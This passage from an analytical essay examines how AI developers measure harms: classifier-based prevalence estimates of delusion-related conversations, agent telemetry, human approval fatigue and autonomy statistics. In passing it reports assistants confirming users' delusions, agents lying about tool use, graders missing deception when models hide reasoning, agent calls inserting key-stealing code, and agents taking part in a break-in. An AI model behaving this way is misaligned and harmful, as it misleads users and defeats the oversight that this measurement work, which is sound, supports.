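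The attack was less reliable against Google's pipeline. At an ε of 25, between 15% and 51% of its answers were correct, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. At an ε of 50, all of its answers were correct when the pipeline ran on Qwen. The researchers used higher values of ε than any in Liu and colleagues' main tests, and they deliberately made the pipeline vulnerable by using the possible diseases as its keyword list. One of the researchers, Peter Kairouz of Google, also helped to design the pipeline. Knop and Liu had written that their guarantee makes it "impossible" for the model to reveal sensitive data. That claim is too strong, because a guarantee with a large ε allows a great deal to leak.

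## Counting cases with classifier flags

To count cases, Anthropic recommends asking a language model fixed questions about each conversation. This makes the model a classifier, and each "yes" is a classifier flag. For example, a developer can ask the model whether the user in each of a million conversations believes someone is persecuting them, then add up the flags. But the total may be far from the number of users who hold such a belief, because false alarms can outnumber correct flags when cases are rare.

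### From flagged share to prevalence

Two numbers describe a classifier's errors. Its *sensitivity* (Se) is the share of true cases that it flags, and its *specificity* (Sp) is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. If the true prevalence is *p*, the flagged share *q* consists of correct flags plus false alarms:

*q* = *p* × Se + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

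In an invented example, a classifier flags 0.15% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 80%. The estimate then depends almost entirely on its specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated prevalence | Share of flags that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 99.95% | 0.125% | 67% |
| 99.90% | 0.063% | 33% |
| 99.85% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the specificity by a tenth of a percentage point reduces the estimate from one conversation in 800 to zero. Sensitivity matters much less here. If it were 60% instead of 80%, the estimate in the first row would rise from 0.125% to 0.167%. With a specificity below 99.85%, the formula gives a negative prevalence, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong.

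Few developers could measure specificity this precisely without a very large test. If people read 1,000 harmless conversations and the classifier flags none, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which is twice the total flagged share in the example. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to read about 15,000 harmless conversations.

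Changes over time are easier to estimate if the classifier's error rates stay the same. If the flagged share rises from 0.15% to 0.20% between two months, the true prevalence has risen by about 0.063 percentage points at any of the three specificities, because subtracting one month from the other cancels out the false alarms. The percentage increase is less certain because it depends on the specificity. It is 50% if the specificity is 99.95% and 100% if it is 99.90%, so a claim that cases have doubled depends on the specificity as much as a prevalence estimate does.

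### Checking both sides of the flag

A researcher who can read some of the conversations doesn't need to know the classifier's error rates in advance. In two-stage checking, the classifier flags some conversations, and people then read random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged ones.

Suppose a classifier flags 1,500 of a million conversations. (All numbers here are invented.) People read 300 of the flagged conversations and confirm 240, or 80%, so the flagged group probably contains about 1,200 true cases. They also read 20,000 of the 998,500 unflagged conversations and find two cases, or 0.01%, which suggests that the classifier missed about 100. The total is about 1,300 cases, a prevalence of 0.13%.

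Nearly all the risk that this total is too low comes from the unflagged group. For the flagged group, the 95% margin of error is about 70 cases in either direction. But finding two cases in a sample of 20,000 unflagged conversations is consistent with about 12 to 360 missed cases in the whole unflagged group. The classifier's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 77% to 99%.

Each case that readers find in the unflagged group adds about 50 to the total, while each confirmed flag adds only five. If a reader mistakes a short story for a real delusion, the error inflates the total ten times as much in the unflagged group, so it makes sense to have a second person check every case found there.

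Nearly all unflagged conversations are harmless, so a small sample of them puts only a loose limit on how many cases the classifier missed. Someone who read only 1,000 to save time would have a 90% chance of finding no cases. The upper bound from the rule of three would then be 3,000 missed cases, more than twice as many as the classifier found.

Many classifiers give each conversation a score and flag those above a cut-off, so missed cases are likely to have scores just below it. Researchers can read more of these near misses and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. Suppose 10,000 conversations fall just below the cut-off. Readers check 2,000 of them and find 16 cases, then check 18,000 of the remaining 988,500 and find none. The estimate of missed cases is 80, with an upper limit of about 290 instead of 360. The improvement is modest for the same amount of reading because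 the remaining group is so large that even a tiny rate of missed cases would add many to the total.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, suggest a similar approach for failures that happen once in 10 million conversations. They list it as future work for OpenAI, where they did the study.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% of users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It called this an initial analysis and warned that small differences in measurement could significantly change such figures. It also said that some false alarms are necessary to detect a useful share of real cases.

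In the post, OpenAI doesn't report a sensitivity, specificity or margin of error for these estimates, or say whether it corrected them for classifier errors. If 0.07% were simply the share of users a classifier flagged, then at a specificity of 99.93% every flag could be a false alarm.

False alarms are a bigger problem when counting users than when counting messages, because each message a user sends is another chance for one. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, and a single flag is enough to count the user. (These numbers are also invented.) Someone who sends 50 messages in a week has about a 0.05% chance of being counted by mistake. False alarms would make up only a tenth of a message rate of 0.01% but could account for most of a user rate of 0.07%. They would also occur mainly among heavy users, so a researcher might conclude that heavy use is associated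 with psychosis when those users only had more messages that could be wrongly flagged.

It is also unclear who the 0.07% includes. OpenAI's guide for recognising mental health problems covers milder signs such as isolated delusions, but the published estimate covers only possible emergencies related to psychosis or mania. The man who calmly asks about a parked van might meet the broader definition but not the narrower one. Some people show more than one type of risk, so the three user estimates can't be added together. The share of users with at least one of the three (signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal planning, or heightened emotional attachment) could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.37%.

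The post also reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' replies in serious mental health conversations and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. This figure is not a check on the prevalence estimates, because the clinicians judged whether a reply was desirable, not whether the user was ill. Their agreement on desirability was moderate. If they had each rated half of the replies undesirable, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54.

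OpenAI published the estimates when it announced that its latest model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in these conversations. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. His warning is a better reason to doubt the reported improvement than the 0.07%, which didn't make OpenAI look good. Outsiders can't check either figure without access to the conversations.

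### The random sample of Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues disclosed much more about how they got their 0.076%. To save money, they used two models in sequence. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations and passed on 110,233 of them, or 7.35%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales, including reality distortion potential and the user's vulnerability. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations rated severe for reality distortion potential.

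Not all of these involved delusions. The instructions for "severe" include an assistant that confirms a government conspiracy and one that praises a user's plan to invest their life savings according to the phases of the moon. They exclude role-play that the user enters knowingly. The screening model also removed conversations with users who showed malicious intent, since the researchers did not want the assistant to empower them. If the man had asked for help harming his neighbours, his conversation might have been left out even if the assistant had confirmed his suspicions.

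To test the screening, the researchers ran both models on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The small model dropped about 12% of the conversations that the larger one rated moderate or severe on any scale. If it also dropped 12% of the severe reality distortion cases in the random sample, the corrected rate would be 0.086%. The true correction may be smaller, because the small model tended to drop fewer severe cases than mild ones.

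But the test doesn't show how many cases both models missed, because it treats the larger model's ratings as correct. The small model forwarded 21.6% of the rated conversations, about three times the share in the random sample. Random conversations probably include more routine coding, which is easy to rule out. They could also include more borderline cases that the small model drops, and the 12% figure would not reflect them.

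The researchers tested the larger model separately against human judgement. One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. All the conversations were in English and came from users who had sent feedback, and the researchers deliberately oversampled severe cases. The model matched the person's rating exactly 260 times (74.3%) and was within one severity level 337 times (96.3%).

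A model's ratings can all be within one level of the correct rating and still give a badly wrong count of severe cases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 conversations are truly moderate and 1,000 are truly severe. If the model rates a tenth of the moderate ones as severe and a fifth of the severe ones as moderate, every rating is within one level, but the count of severe conversations is 1,800 instead of 1,000.

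Fifty conversations are also far too few to measure how often the model wrongly rates a harmless conversation as severe. Even if the model had made no such error on the reality distortion scale, the test alone couldn't rule out a false-alarm rate of 6% or more. The real rate must be much lower, since the model rated only about 1% of the 110,233 conversations as severe. But the test couldn't have detected a rate of 0.5%, which would account for about half of those severe ratings.

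The 95% interval around 0.076% runs from about 0.072% to 0.080%. Sharma and colleagues calculated it with the Wilson score, a standard method that accounts only for chance in which conversations were sampled. It assumes that the screening missed no cases and that every severe rating was correct. Errors in the ratings could easily be larger than the interval. The researchers warn against treating their results as high-precision estimates.

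The validation was even more limited for distortions that had actually occurred. The researchers adjusted the model's instructions until its ratings agreed with their own on a handful of real examples. They argue that if the classifier were prone to false alarms, they would have seen many obvious mistakes when they searched a larger set of conversations for those examples. The search would probably have exposed a false-alarm rate of several per cent, but a rate of 0.02% could have gone unnoticed. That rate would account for over a third of the 0.048% of conversations flagged for actual reality distortion.

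Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts and rating scales, so another developer could run the same measurement on its own product. Two-stage checking would make the comparison far more useful. Without it, two developers could get different rates from the same prompts because one product attracts more fiction writers and the classifier sometimes mistakes fiction for delusion.

### When the definition changes

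When a developer improves its classifier, the new figures may not be comparable with the old ones. OpenAI warned of this when it published its October estimates. Suppose a developer reports that 0.10% of users showed signs of delusion in June, then broadens its definition and reports 0.15% for July. If the new definition gives 0.16% for June, the rate fell slightly, even though the published figures show a 50% rise. The developer could detect this by running both versions of the classifier on the data from at least one month.

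A change in how a developer draws the sample can have the same effect. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides statistics on how people use ChatGPT. According to an earlier version of the dataset's documentation, *Download data and methodology*, OpenAI had previously chosen conversations at random and then one message from each. For Signals it chose messages at random instead, which changed some of the reported shares.

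Counting conversations and counting messages can give very different results if some conversations are much longer than others. Suppose 90 conversations about cooking have two messages each and ten about relationships have 80 each. Relationships make up 10% of the conversations but 82% of the messages. A reader who compared the first figure from one study with the second from another might think that ChatGPT users had started talking mostly about their relationships.

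Williams and colleagues avoided changes in definition by freezing their classifiers. They wanted to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5 models and had new models rewrite replies that earlier models had given. A language model then graded each reply on 20 types of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the grading instructions before release and used the same ones on real conversations afterwards.

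The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the later measurements. This is evidence that the simulation works, but not that the grader is accurate. If the grader mistakes fiction for dangerous advice, it will do so in both the simulated and the real replies, and the two rates will agree even though both are too high. The researchers acknowledge that their measurement procedure is imperfect.

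Freezing the grader's instructions doesn't guarantee constant error rates either. The grader relies on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception. If a later model writes down less of its reasoning, the same grader may miss more cases, which would make the misbehaviour appear to have become less common.

Even with the same grader, rates can vary widely from week to week. For the typical type of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation during the life of one model than between that model and the next. Some of this variation may have come from updates that OpenAI made without releasing a new model. Anyone comparing one week before a release with one week after it could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model.

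### Validation on different conversations

A classifier's specificity depends on which harmless conversations it is run on. As an invented example, suppose a classifier for delusions catches 80% of real cases, and its only false alarms are on stories about surveillance, 5% of which it flags. Such stories make up 1% of conversations in a public dataset, so the false-alarm rate there is 0.05% and the specificity is 99.95%. On the developer's own product they make up 2%, so the specificity is 99.90%. If the classifier flags 0.15% of conversations on that product, a developer who used the specificity from the public dataset would estimate a prevalence of 0.125%, twice the correct figure of 0.063%.

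For Signals, OpenAI compared its classifiers' labels with human labels on WildChat instead of on ChatGPT conversations, so researchers did not have to read users' private messages. Signals addresses broad questions, such as whether a message concerns work, so moderate errors may not matter much. The same approach would be much riskier for a rare and sensitive problem such as delusions.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, measured how far misbehaviour rates estimated from WildChat differ from those in ChatGPT. They had five recent OpenAI models each write a new final reply to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. A language model graded the replies for 19 types of misbehaviour, and Sheahan and Carroll compared the results with rates from at least 200,000 real ChatGPT conversations per model.

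On average, the WildChat rates were within about a factor of three of the real ones, and 95% were within a factor of 11. This is surprisingly close for conversations from 2023 and 2024, and good enough to distinguish common failures from very rare ones. But if the real rate were 0.07%, a threefold error could make it appear to be 0.02% or 0.21%. The errors were also about 37 times as large for the six types of misbehaviour most closely related to agents, such as lying about tool use.

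The same grader assessed both sets of conversations, so the study doesn't directly show whether a classifier that is accurate on WildChat would also be accurate on ChatGPT, but it gives developers reason not to assume so. About 67% of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Testing on such short conversations would reveal little about whether a classifier can detect a suspicion that grows over several weeks.

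Sharma and colleagues faced a similar problem because they read conversations only with permission, and they had permission to read only those that users had rated. Those conversations came from the right product but had a different mix of subjects and far more cases. A developer could do better by asking a random sample of users for permission to read their conversations, though users with the most sensitive conversations may refuse.

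Some conversations are missing even from a developer's own sample. Signals excludes messages from users who opted out of training on their data, deleted conversations, and accounts OpenAI has banned. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats and conversations with file attachments. People who believe they are being watched could well opt out of data sharing or delete their chats. If many do, the measured prevalence will be too low, and two-stage checking of the remaining conversations won't correct it.

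### The privacy cost of scanning

A developer can publish much less detail about its users than it classifies. For each month of OpenAI's Signals data, software classifies 100,000 messages after removing personal details and separating them from users' accounts. The data dictionary lists 24 detailed topics, including "relationships and personal reflection" and "health, fitness, beauty or self-care", but the public files combine them into seven broad categories. Messages about relationships, for example, appear under "Self-expression", along with greetings and games. OpenAI also adds noise for differential privacy.

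These protections apply to what OpenAI publishes, but software has still read the messages. The guarantee is weaker for someone who has sent hundreds of messages, because ε is set at 2 for each one. Combining topics and adding noise also make such a release unsuitable for studying rare harms. A problem that affects 0.01% of messages would appear in only about ten of a month's 100,000.

A developer needs only a random sample to estimate prevalence, but has to scan far more conversations to intervene. OpenAI sends some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. This requires software to check for signs of distress during conversations, including those of people who are well. A user who would accept being counted anonymously once a month might object to having every message checked for signs of mental illness.

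The labels can be more sensitive than the messages. The man never told the assistant that he was ill, but a flag for possible delusions would record a suspicion that he was. Flags can also be wrong, as about 300 of the 1,500 were in the earlier example of two-stage checking. If the developer kept those flags with the users' accounts, people who had written a thriller or asked about a real stalker could have a suspected mental illness on file. A leak or a court order could then reveal the label without the conversation that would show it was a mistake. This could happen if a company keeps scores longer than text, as Anthropic may do with conversations that breach its usage policy.

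Two-stage checking reduces errors in the count but intrudes further on users' privacy. Readers in that example would review 20,000 conversations that the classifier labeled harmless to find two that were not. At one minute each, this would take more than 330 hours and expose thousands of people's private conversations to strangers. Removing names first would help, but readers would still need to see enough of the text to tell a delusion from a story.

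The unit of analysis affects privacy too. To report that 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a developer must know which flags belong to the same person, at least until it has finished counting. It can use temporary codes in place of account numbers and delete the codes afterwards, but then it can't tell whether it is counting the same people from one month to the next.

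## Tracing what agents did with telemetry

A classifier might flag the man's conversation from day 20 for delusion, but the complaint is on the housing authority's website. Researchers need agent telemetry, which usually has one record per tool call, to find out how often agents take actions like this and whether anyone checks them first.

### What a record contains

The record of the man's complaint might look like this (all the details are invented):

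| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Browser: submit form | What kinds of action do agents take? |
| Arguments | Address of the complaint page, the neighbours' names, the complaint | Whom or what did the action affect? |
| Time | Started at 15:42:10, lasted 2 seconds | How long do agents work without a person? |
| Permission mode | Ask before submitting | How much autonomy did the user grant? |
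| Approval | Given after 3 seconds | Could a person have stopped the action? |
| Interruption | None | When do people step in? |
| Result | Accepted, with a reference number | Did the action take effect? |

No field records whether anyone can undo the action. A researcher has to judge that from the tool, its arguments and the result. The man could perhaps withdraw his complaint, but a housing officer may already have called the neighbours.

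*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on agent security, gives a sample record with more fields, including the user, the session, the model version, the step in the agent's plan and the permission the agent used. An investigator could use these fields to list every call in a session that used a particular permission after the agent changed its plan. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, defines common names for fields such as a tool call's arguments and result, which makes it easier to combine records from different products.

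An entry in the approval field may not mean that anyone reviewed the action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if people approve actions as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings suggest. As evidence of real review, it lists how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows what the action would affect. It also recommends testing reviewers directly with proposals that contain deliberate errors, while the software blocks those actions before they can do damage.

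By default, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Hyrax, a software site that reported the company's figures. That rate alone doesn't show inattention, because nearly all the commands may have been harmless. But in a test with dangerous commands, people blocked only 143 of 1,053, and the share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The man's approval after three seconds therefore doesn't show that he read the complaint.

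Similar words can also describe different events. *HERA* (2026), a study of an agent that takes measurements on quantum devices, counts any message from the operator as an intervention. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that about 7% of chats in one of its modes had at least one interruption. There, the software interrupts the user after a safety classifier blocks an action. Comparing the two rates requires knowing these definitions.

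Durations vary in the same way. *HERA* leaves out time the agent spends waiting for the operator. The SyFI Trace Atlas, a set of coding-agent records from the University of Washington, also leaves out waits for people but includes waits for tools. An agent that starts a two-hour software test and waits for the result would appear in the Atlas to have worked for two hours.

### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

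Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's API. The calls come from thousands of customers, but Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which belong to the same session, so it analysed each one in isolation. The second is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, but only for one product that people use mostly for software.

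Anthropic measured how long each turn in Claude Code lasted, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median stayed near 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

The increase was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and suggests that users also came to trust the tool, set it harder tasks and benefited from improvements to the product. But the chart shows a seven-day average and users may switch to new models gradually, so a new model could still have caused a smooth rise. The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January. This could reflect new users rather than a loss of trust, because the number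 of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. This is weak support because METR's figure measures how long the work would take a person, while Anthropic's measures how long Claude runs per turn. Anthropic itself says the two are not directly comparable. Its data on its own staff is more relevant. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Anthropic's employees may be unusually good at using the company's own tool.

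The study also measured how people supervise the agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

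The reasons for interruptions only partly support this view. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the largest group, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Interruptions are often a matter of convenience, so a rising rate doesn't necessarily mean people are catching more dangerous actions. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input.

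Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. By contrast, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification in almost 18,000 coding sessions, about 69% of them with Claude Code. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns, close to the rate for Anthropic's newer users, but in 45.7% of turns they objected to the agent's output, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. If that is typical, a count of interruptions misses most of the times people correct an agent.

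Anthropic had Claude judge each API call from the instructions and conversation around it. In 80% of calls the agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and in 73% a person appeared to be involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was less common when the agent's goal was more complex, falling from 87% of calls for the simplest goals to 67% for the most complex.

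The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls, so sampling error could change it by only about 0.02 percentage points. Mistakes in Claude's judgement could easily change it more. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could, but its staff couldn't read the customers' records because of privacy rules.

A low rate per call can also mean a much higher rate per session. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every session has 50 calls and irreversible actions fall among them at random. The share of sessions with at least one irreversible action would be 1 − 0.992^50, or about 33%. The true share is probably lower, because some agents send emails all day and others never do, but Anthropic can't calculate it without linking the calls in each session.

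Simulated actions look the same as real ones in this data. The group of calls with the highest average risk, 6.0 out of 10, involved adding hidden code to ordinary software features to steal API keys. Anthropic believes many of these calls were security tests. It can't tell whether an agent that ordered a cryptocurrency trade was connected to a real exchange. The 0.8% may therefore include actions that had no effect outside a test.

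The 73% figure for human involvement could be too high, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, or too low, because a person may check an agent's work later in software that Anthropic can't see. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked at 230 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) that agents had written and projects had accepted. Another person had reviewed 55.7% of them on GitHub, the site where the projects keep their code. The agent's own log may include none of these reviews.

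### Two ways to misread the totals

Busy products count for more in a sample of tool calls, just as heavy users count for more in a sample of conversations. Suppose that 1,000 deployments use an API, of which 100 are coding products that make 500 calls each and 900 are other products that make 10 each. The coding products make 50,000 of the 59,000 calls, or 85%. If they ask a person to approve every call and the other products never do, a researcher will find human approval in 85% of calls, even though 90% of deployments have none.

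Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the API calls in Anthropic's study, but the study can't show what share of deployments are for coding. Coding agents make many small edits and test runs, and Anthropic warns that its sampling overrepresents deployments that work this way. The Decoder based its headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, on the share of calls.

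Calls are the right unit for estimating how many irreversible actions agents take in total. To estimate how many deployments lack human approval, a researcher could pick deployments at random and examine calls from each, or weight every call by one divided by the number of calls from its deployment. Both methods require each call to be labeled with its deployment.

A second error arises when some users leave. In another invented example, 100 people start using an agent. Eighty of them are cautious and auto-approve its actions in 10% of their sessions, while the other 20 do so in 60%. The average is

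0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%.

After a few months, 60 of the cautious users have stopped using the product. That leaves 20 people from each group, and the average auto-approval rate is now 35%. A chart of auto-approval by experience would show a steep rise, although nobody auto-approves more often than before.

Differences between users could account for some of the rise in auto-approval that Anthropic reports. Its post plots the rate against the number of sessions a user has had, but does not show how individual users changed. The users in the chart all signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the post on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

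One check is to look at the first 50 sessions of the people who later reached 750. If they already auto-approved over 40% of those sessions, experience explains little of their higher rate. If they started near 20%, their own behaviour changed, though the reason could be that they came to trust the agent more or that they found the setting.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is even less suited to following individuals, because its roughly 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each. It found that an expert's prompt led to about 12 actions by Claude, and a novice's to about five. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, which Claude judged from the conversation, so the gap doesn't show that people delegate more as they gain experience with the tool. The study also left out sessions run without a person at the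 keyboard, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's use and are presumably where agents have the most autonomy.

### Harm spread over many agents

Suppose 300 accounts each ask an agent to send one complaint about the same tenant. Each session contains one ordinary form submission with one approval, so no individual record looks like harassment. An investigator would find the campaign only by comparing the records and noticing the same name in the tool-call arguments.

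A task can also be split between agents, for example if one looks up an address, another writes a letter and a third sends it. OpenTelemetry's conventions handle this with traces. A trace covers one request from beginning to end, and each timed step within it, such as a model call or tool call, is a span. If every agent passes the trace's identifier to the next, an investigator can put the steps in order.

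The identifier may not reach the next agent. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five cooperating agents that each write their own log, so following one request requires joining the logs of all the agents it reached. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, treats records of messages and handovers between agents as a separate level of logging, because a log of every tool call can still lack them.

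In *BTS-AgentBench*, Kim and Lee (2026) examined 216 agent failures on tasks they had built from equipment records. Linking each failure to the agent's replies and tool results revealed additional errors, such as wrong tool arguments and skipped steps, in 202 cases (93.5%). This supports linking as a way to diagnose failures, but because these were test tasks, it doesn't show how often unlinked records hide real harm.

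METR reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and exchanged messages with one another, so any one agent's log could have shown only part of the attack. An attacker who spreads work across several developers' models would be even harder to trace, because no single developer would have all the records.

### Records outside the developer

Companies that use agents often keep their own telemetry. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* pooled Claude Code records from clients of Jellyfish, which sells software for managing engineering teams, and linked many of the records to the code those clients produced. This required no help from Anthropic beyond Claude Code's built-in logging, and it added data on outcomes that an AI developer may not have. Turns in the top 0.1% by length led to about 20 times as many commits (saved changes to code) as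 turns outside the top 10%.

In Jellyfish's data, the 99.9th-percentile turn for Claude Opus 4.6 lasted 70 to 100 minutes, well above Anthropic's figure of 45 minutes. The two figures cover different periods and users, and Jellyfish's includes idle time within a turn. For example, one agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Jellyfish concludes that Opus 4.7 can run for longer, but that model's 99.9th-percentile turn peaked early at over 150 minutes and then settled near 90, within the range for Opus 4.6.

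Jellyfish also reports that 83% of these very long turns had low supervision, meaning the user was active at most 30% of the time. But Jellyfish ends a turn when the user types something, so a long turn will almost always contain little user activity, and the 83% may follow mostly from that definition. Its records also don't show whether a user stopped the agent or added information, so they can't be used to measure how often people intervened to prevent a mistake.

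Some agent records are public. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions from GitHub's agent platform, with 28.5 million tool calls and their arguments and results. Public projects display these logs on their pages, so the researchers didn't need GitHub's help or developers to opt in. The dataset includes failed sessions, which *SWE-chat* tends to miss because it depends on developers who install a logging tool and save its records with their code. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions had been abandoned and never recorded, *SWE-chat*'s average success score would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100, counting each abandoned session as zero.

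*AgentLogs* leaves out private projects and agents that run on a developer's own computer, and GitHub's Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of the runs for which the platform recorded an agent. A change in logging can also look like a change in use. Between 24 November and 8 December 2025, 35,080 of 54,299 sessions were requests for code review, a type that hardly appears at other times. Richards and colleagues think that GitHub briefly recorded these requests as agent sessions. Anyone who plotted daily sessions without checking their type would see a surge in agent use.

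Public registers list what agents can do but don't record their actions. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), seven experts recorded 45 features for each of 30 agents, which they chose from 95 candidates. Twelve of the 30 agents either give users no way to monitor usage or only notify them when they reach a limit, so some customers may have few records to share. Five don't let users take part while the agent is working, so if a developer reported few interruptions for one of them, the cause would be the product's design rather than users' trust in it.

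*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes another source, the code that connects a model to its tools. Reviewers score this code, without usage records, for the impact the agent could have and the oversight it allows. A regulator could use these scores to choose which deployments to request telemetry from.

### What telemetry exposes

The fields that reveal the most about harm are also the most sensitive. A tool call's arguments can include passwords, customers' names and unpublished code, and its result can contain a whole file. Users may also paste passwords into their replies to an agent, and these can end up in the log. In Anthropic's study, requests for missing credentials, tokens or access made up 12% of the reasons Claude Code stopped to consult a user.

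Researchers can remove this content, but they can then answer fewer questions from the remaining records. TraceLab, a dataset of coding sessions from 43 developers, omits all prompts, tool inputs and agent output. Microsoft researchers studied 13.5 million Copilot conversations and published only aggregate results. Such data can show how long agents work and how many calls they make, but not whether an action was reversible. A command that lists files and one that deletes them both appear as a use of the shell, the program that runs typed commands. In *AgentLogs*, which keeps tool inputs, 37.4% of tool calls involve the shell.

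As a compromise, software could label each action, for instance as "reads", "changes" or "deletes", before discarding the arguments. To find campaigns like the 300 complaints, a developer could also replace each name with a code computed with a secret key. The same name would always produce the same code, so an investigator could match records without reading the name. But a misspelled name would produce a different code, and nobody could correct a wrong label once the arguments were gone.

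Telemetry can also expose trade secrets, because the sequence of an agent's calls shows how a business has designed its product even if the content is missing. Anthropic cannot link API calls into sessions, which gives its customers some protection but limits safety research. The company has called for privacy-preserving ways to link calls.

Employers can also use these records to surveil employees. GitKraken's *Agent Autonomy Score* describes a measure that rates individual developers by how often they have sessions with at least ten tool calls. The company advises managers to pair low scorers with an "Autonomy Power User", though it admits that a 50-call session that achieved nothing scores higher than a ten-call session that produced a new feature. Developers who know about the score have a reason to let agents run longer and interrupt them less. Their telemetry would then partly reflect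 what their employer rewards, and a researcher could mistake the longer, less interrupted sessions for growing trust in the agent.

To check whether people review what they approve, researchers need the time of each prompt and click. Those times also show an employer when someone was at their desk. A company could give researchers the times without names and withhold them from managers. On a team of four, though, a manager might still recognise the one person who works at midnight.

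## Following and comparing the same users

Anthropic's chart of auto-approval could not show whether any individual user had changed, because cautious users may have left. Similarly, if more users tell an assistant that they are being watched, its existing users may have become more suspicious, or people who already felt watched may have started using it. A researcher can distinguish these explanations only by observing the same people more than once.

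To find out whether the assistant is responsible, the researcher also needs a comparison, such as with similar people who used a different version, and measures of outcomes outside the chat, such as sleep. A survey-linked panel can provide all of this, but many panels provide only part.

### Population trends and individual change

Microsoft's records of its Bing Copilot chatbot show how misleading a trend across all users can be. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied users whose first recorded conversation took place between April and September 2024, following at least three months with none. They sampled about 1,000 of these users' conversations from each day and separately collected all 812,650 conversations from 11,905 of the users.

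In the daily samples, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, and requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Most of the overall trend came from newcomers, who behaved differently from earlier users from the start, rather than from people learning to give the chatbot harder work. Individual users barely changed. Their sentences became 6–10% longer over their time using Copilot, about a third of the increase in the daily samples. Messages per conversation rose in the daily samples but fell among moderately active users.

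Frequent users also differed from occasional ones in their very first conversations. A chart of behaviour by experience, like Anthropic's, would have made this difference look like learning.

The study is limited evidence that people don't change. Hicke and Tomlinson point out that an average can hide users changing in opposite directions. They identified people by logins and cookies, so someone who cleared their cookies could be counted as a new user, and the researchers would then attribute any change in that person's habits to new users. They also measured features such as sentence length and type of task and didn't survey users, so they couldn't detect whether a person's mood got worse while that person kept asking for the same kinds of help.

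### One survey joined to logs

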